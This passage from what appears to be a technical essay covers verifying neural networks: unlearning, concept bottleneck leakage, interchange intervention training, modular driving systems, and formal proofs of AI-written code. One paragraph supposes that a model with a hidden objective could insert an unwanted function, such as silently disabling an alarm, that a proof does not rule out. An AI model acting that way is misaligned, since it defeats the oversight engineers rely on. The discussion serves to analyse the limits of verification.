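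To check the result, the developer deletes the group and tests whether the model has lost its knowledge of cyberattacks and kept its other abilities. The model could pass this test without following the plan. Some texts about cyberattacks may have lacked the label, in which case they trained the whole network. The rest of the network might also learn similar knowledge from harmless texts about programming. If the test questions don't reveal the remaining knowledge, the developer will wrongly conclude that it is gone. Similarly, the "unlearning" methods that Shone and Dunlap examined had mostly hidden knowledge without removing it.

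Deleting the group can also damage other functions. The mask blocks changes to weights, but the group's values still flow to the rest of the network when it runs, and other functions may come to depend on them. The group is therefore not isolated the way partitions are in aircraft software.

### Naming the values in between

A concept bottleneck model has an interface that people can read. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses the example of grading arthritis from a knee X-ray. The first network takes the image and outputs a value for each of several named concepts, such as "bone spurs". The second network receives only those values and predicts how severe the arthritis is.

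This is an architecture in the V-model's sense, because it divides the work between two parts and defines what passes between them. A tester can compare the first network's concept values with a doctor's labels, and test the second network on made-up values, without an X-ray. Engineers can train the two networks separately, one after the other, or together, and in the original experiments all three versions made about as many errors as ordinary networks.

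The weakness is that a concept value is usually a number such as 0.83, which can carry information beyond the concept itself. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), which reports experiments on this problem, calls it leakage. In one example, the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". With strict yes-or-no values, the second network could be sure about fours and fives but would have to guess for the other eight digits. If all ten digits were equally common, it would be right 20% + 80% × ½ = 60% of the time.

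The second network can do better with decimal values. The first network might give a 9 the value 0.10 for "is a 4", because 9s look like 4s, and give a 0 only 0.01. The second network can then learn that 0.10 usually means an odd digit. Both networks do well in their own tests, but the second uses information that the interface description doesn't mention.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a formula for the amount:

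leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the right answer, c is the set of yes-or-no concepts and ĉ is the set of decimal values. H measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer remains for someone who knows what follows the bar. In the digit example, the yes-or-no concepts leave one bit of uncertainty in 80% of cases and none in the rest, so H(y | c) is 0.8. If the decimals always revealed whether the digit was odd, the second term would be zero and the leakage would be 0.8 bits.

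Leakage occurs even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls*, random concepts leaked more as their number grew. Training the first network before anyone had chosen a task, adding spare unnamed values, and removing the correlations between concepts each failed to fully prevent leakage. But *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) counts training the networks one after the other as a way to reduce leakage. It considers training them separately the best way to keep the concepts' human meaning, though this lowers accuracy somewhat.

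*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test for this problem, which checking the concepts' accuracy will not reveal. Researchers try to predict the answer from the concepts least related to it. If the network's values for those concepts predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information.

Engineers can stop the decimals from carrying information by rounding every value to 0 or 1. The second network then loses anything useful that the list of concepts left out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that relying on the bottleneck alone can substantially reduce accuracy, so some designs include a route around it. Rounding is better for verification, because ordinary tests measure the lost accuracy, while a route around the bottleneck is an interface that nobody has described.

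### Training on a written algorithm

A bottleneck specifies what one set of values means, and interchange intervention training also specifies how the network should use them. The engineer writes a small program, assigns each of its intermediate values to a group of nodes, and trains the network with the swaps that researchers use to test causal abstraction. After each swap, training adjusts the weights to bring the network's answer closer to the program's answer after the same swap.

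Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that should answer "yes" only if both of its inputs, a and b, are 1. The written design says that the first hidden node holds a and the second holds b. Before the new training, the nodes compute:

first node = 0.45a + 0.05b

second node = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network outputs "yes" if the two nodes' values add up to more than 1. For a = b = 1 the sum is 1.05, and for every other input it is at most 0.55, so the network is right on every input. In the run on a = 0, b = 1, the second node holds 0.5. Suppose we replace the first node's value in that run with 0.45, its value from the run on a = 1, b = 0. Under the design, both inputs now count as 1, so the output should be "yes". But 0.45 + 0.5 is 0.95, so the network outputs "no". Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 give the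 right result.

One training step on a failed swap corrects all 32. The first node then computes about 0.50a + 0.05b, so it still contains a trace of b, although in the design it holds only a. The trace is too small to change any answer, so the swaps don't reveal it. It could still matter to an engineer who relied on the design's description when reusing the node's value elsewhere.

### Does the design survive new situations?

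Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a harder task, with four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 means bottom left, and 7 to 9 means bottom right. They left certain digits out of certain positions in the training examples, then tested the network on the missing combinations. Their design assigned each of the four digits to one quarter of an early layer.

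| Training | Right answers, training examples | Right answers, new combinations | Swaps with the predicted result, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus making each digit readable from its quarter | 99.6% | 0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, plus examples made by swapping digits between pictures | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps inside the network | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
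| Swaps inside the network, but never between positions | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The second row shows that making a value readable doesn't make the network use it, which is also why accurate concept labels are not enough. In the last row, the method worked only when the swaps also moved digits from one position to another, which exposed the network to combinations missing from the training examples. Swapping the pictures themselves did nearly as well, so much of the gain in accuracy may have come from more varied training rather than from the design.

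The difference is clearer in a language task, where the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Training on extra examples gave perfect answers, but very few swaps had the predicted result. Training on the design gave nearly perfect results for both answers and swaps. An engineer who tested only the outputs could not have told which network followed the design.

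On the hardest task, the network mostly did not follow the design. It had to turn commands into movements on a grid, storing the horizontal and vertical distances to a target in separate halves of a layer. On movements in a direction missing from the training examples, the best version was right 15% of the time, and 12% of swaps gave the result the design predicted.

Geiger and colleagues proved that the network follows the design exactly if the training loss is zero for every possible pair of inputs. Nobody can check every pair in a realistic task. The standard training collection has only 60,000 digit images, but these can form about 10³⁸ pairs of squares of four digit images, so the researchers sampled the pairs. The network could therefore still contain an unintended function that responds to something rare.

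The engineer also has to choose which nodes hold which value. In the language task, the early layers worked less well than the later ones. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which used the method to forecast blood sugar in people with diabetes, also found that the choice can change the results. Someone has to write the program, too. For the four digits, the program looks up the correct label of each image, because Geiger and colleagues had no rule for recognising a handwritten 7. The design therefore specifies how the parts combine but not how the hardest part, recognising the digits, works.

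### Modules in a self-driving car

Car makers can avoid some of these problems by building separate parts from the start. In a modular driving system, one part finds the objects around the car, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path. Some or all of these parts may be neural networks. The end-to-end network that Salay and colleagues discussed instead turns sensor data directly into steering.

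The modular system has interfaces in physical units. If the first part reports a pedestrian 30 metres away and a laser measures 20, the tester knows that part is wrong. The tester can also give the planner a made-up list in which a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, and check whether it brakes. When an end-to-end car brakes too late, its outputs don't show whether the network missed the pedestrian or misjudged the distance.

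The case for end-to-end training is that a written interface discards information. If the interface lists only positions and speeds, the planner can't take into account that a pedestrian is looking at a phone, even if the camera shows it clearly. A bottleneck model loses accuracy for the same reason when its list of concepts is incomplete. However, an end-to-end system may need more training data, and in the four-digit task the network without a prescribed structure failed on every new combination. That toy task is weak evidence about traffic. An engineer would have to compare both kinds of system on the same roads.

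A compromise is to keep the named interfaces but train all the parts together, though the leakage experiments suggest caution. The first part could learn to report distracted pedestrians as slightly closer than they are, because this makes the planner brake earlier. The car might drive better, but the reported value would no longer measure distance alone, and a planner that passed its tests with true distances would receive different values on the road. Training the parts separately and checking the interface values against independent instruments keeps each test's results usable.

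### Letting AI write a conventional program

A developer can also ask a language model to write an ordinary program for the task and use it instead of a network. Engineers can review that program, trace its requirements and prove properties of it, as they could with the table-based ACAS Xu.

Formal proof used to be too slow and expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they turned each test's expected result into the formal property that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the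 program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news summary. A program called Rocq checks every step, so nobody needs to read them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models. If the model produces a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is smaller and better tested than the model, so engineers can trust the result without having to trust the model.

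While trying to prove that the libraries don't crash, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. A failed proof attempt can lead an engineer to a particular instruction in the program. This is much more helpful than the counterexamples for ACAS Xu, which identified an input but no faulty part of the network.

This evidence applies only to the program. Claude's weights have no more of a design than before, and a proof about one program doesn't cover the next program Claude writes or the advice it gives. If Claude had a hidden objective, the checker would stop it from passing off a false proof, but Claude could still add an unwanted function that the proved property allows. For example, a proof that a program never crashes doesn't rule out a routine that silently disables an alarm.

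### What the proofs depend on

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat a published method of writing checked programs, with ten attempts at each of 164 short tasks. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, only 5.3% contained any statement about what the result should be, and 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. For most of the others, the checker had confirmed, for example, that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right.

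The published method didn't call for such statements, so the low figures reflect how people report "verified" programs more than what Claude can do. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that follows the left arm of the V quite closely. One AI agent divides the problem into components, another writes a specification for each, a third writes the code, and a fourth works on the proofs. Each finished component must refer to its specification. Even so, 11% of the programs in one set of tasks and 15% in another failed tests that the system hadn't been given.

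Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, and the proof is trivial, but the program gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. The error is in the specification, which doesn't refine the requirement. To catch this kind of error, a person who knows what the function is for still has to read the specification, though it is much shorter than the code and the proof.

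The proofs also depend on a description of the machine. Anthropic's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) approves of proving properties of the compiled program, because engineers then don't have to trust the compiler. But Keles points out that the models of the processor and of Linux also need checking, and wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved.

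Testing can help check such descriptions. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of what Python programs should do. Researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known special cases. Because the interpreter had been proved to follow the formal description, these tests also checked the description against real Python.

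### Tasks that need a network

An AI-written program is a good option wherever engineers can specify the right answer. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard, which is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash. ACAS Xu would also qualify, because its table specifies the right answers.

*What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) responds to sudden enthusiasm for TLA+, a language used to specify and check system designs. Wayne says the basic limit of verification is that engineers must first define a property to check. Keles thinks defining such properties gets harder as software gets closer to its users, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can measure some things about a seat, but no formula defines a good one.

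Such a program cannot recognise pedestrians on its own, for a related reason. A language model could write the code that reads the camera, checks that the image is valid and applies the brakes, and could prove that the brakes engage whenever the detector reports a pedestrian. But neither people nor language models have a set of rules that detects pedestrians well enough, so the program would have to call a trained network, which still has no design levels. Programs that hold a conversation or judge whether an answer is honest would need a trained network for the same reason.
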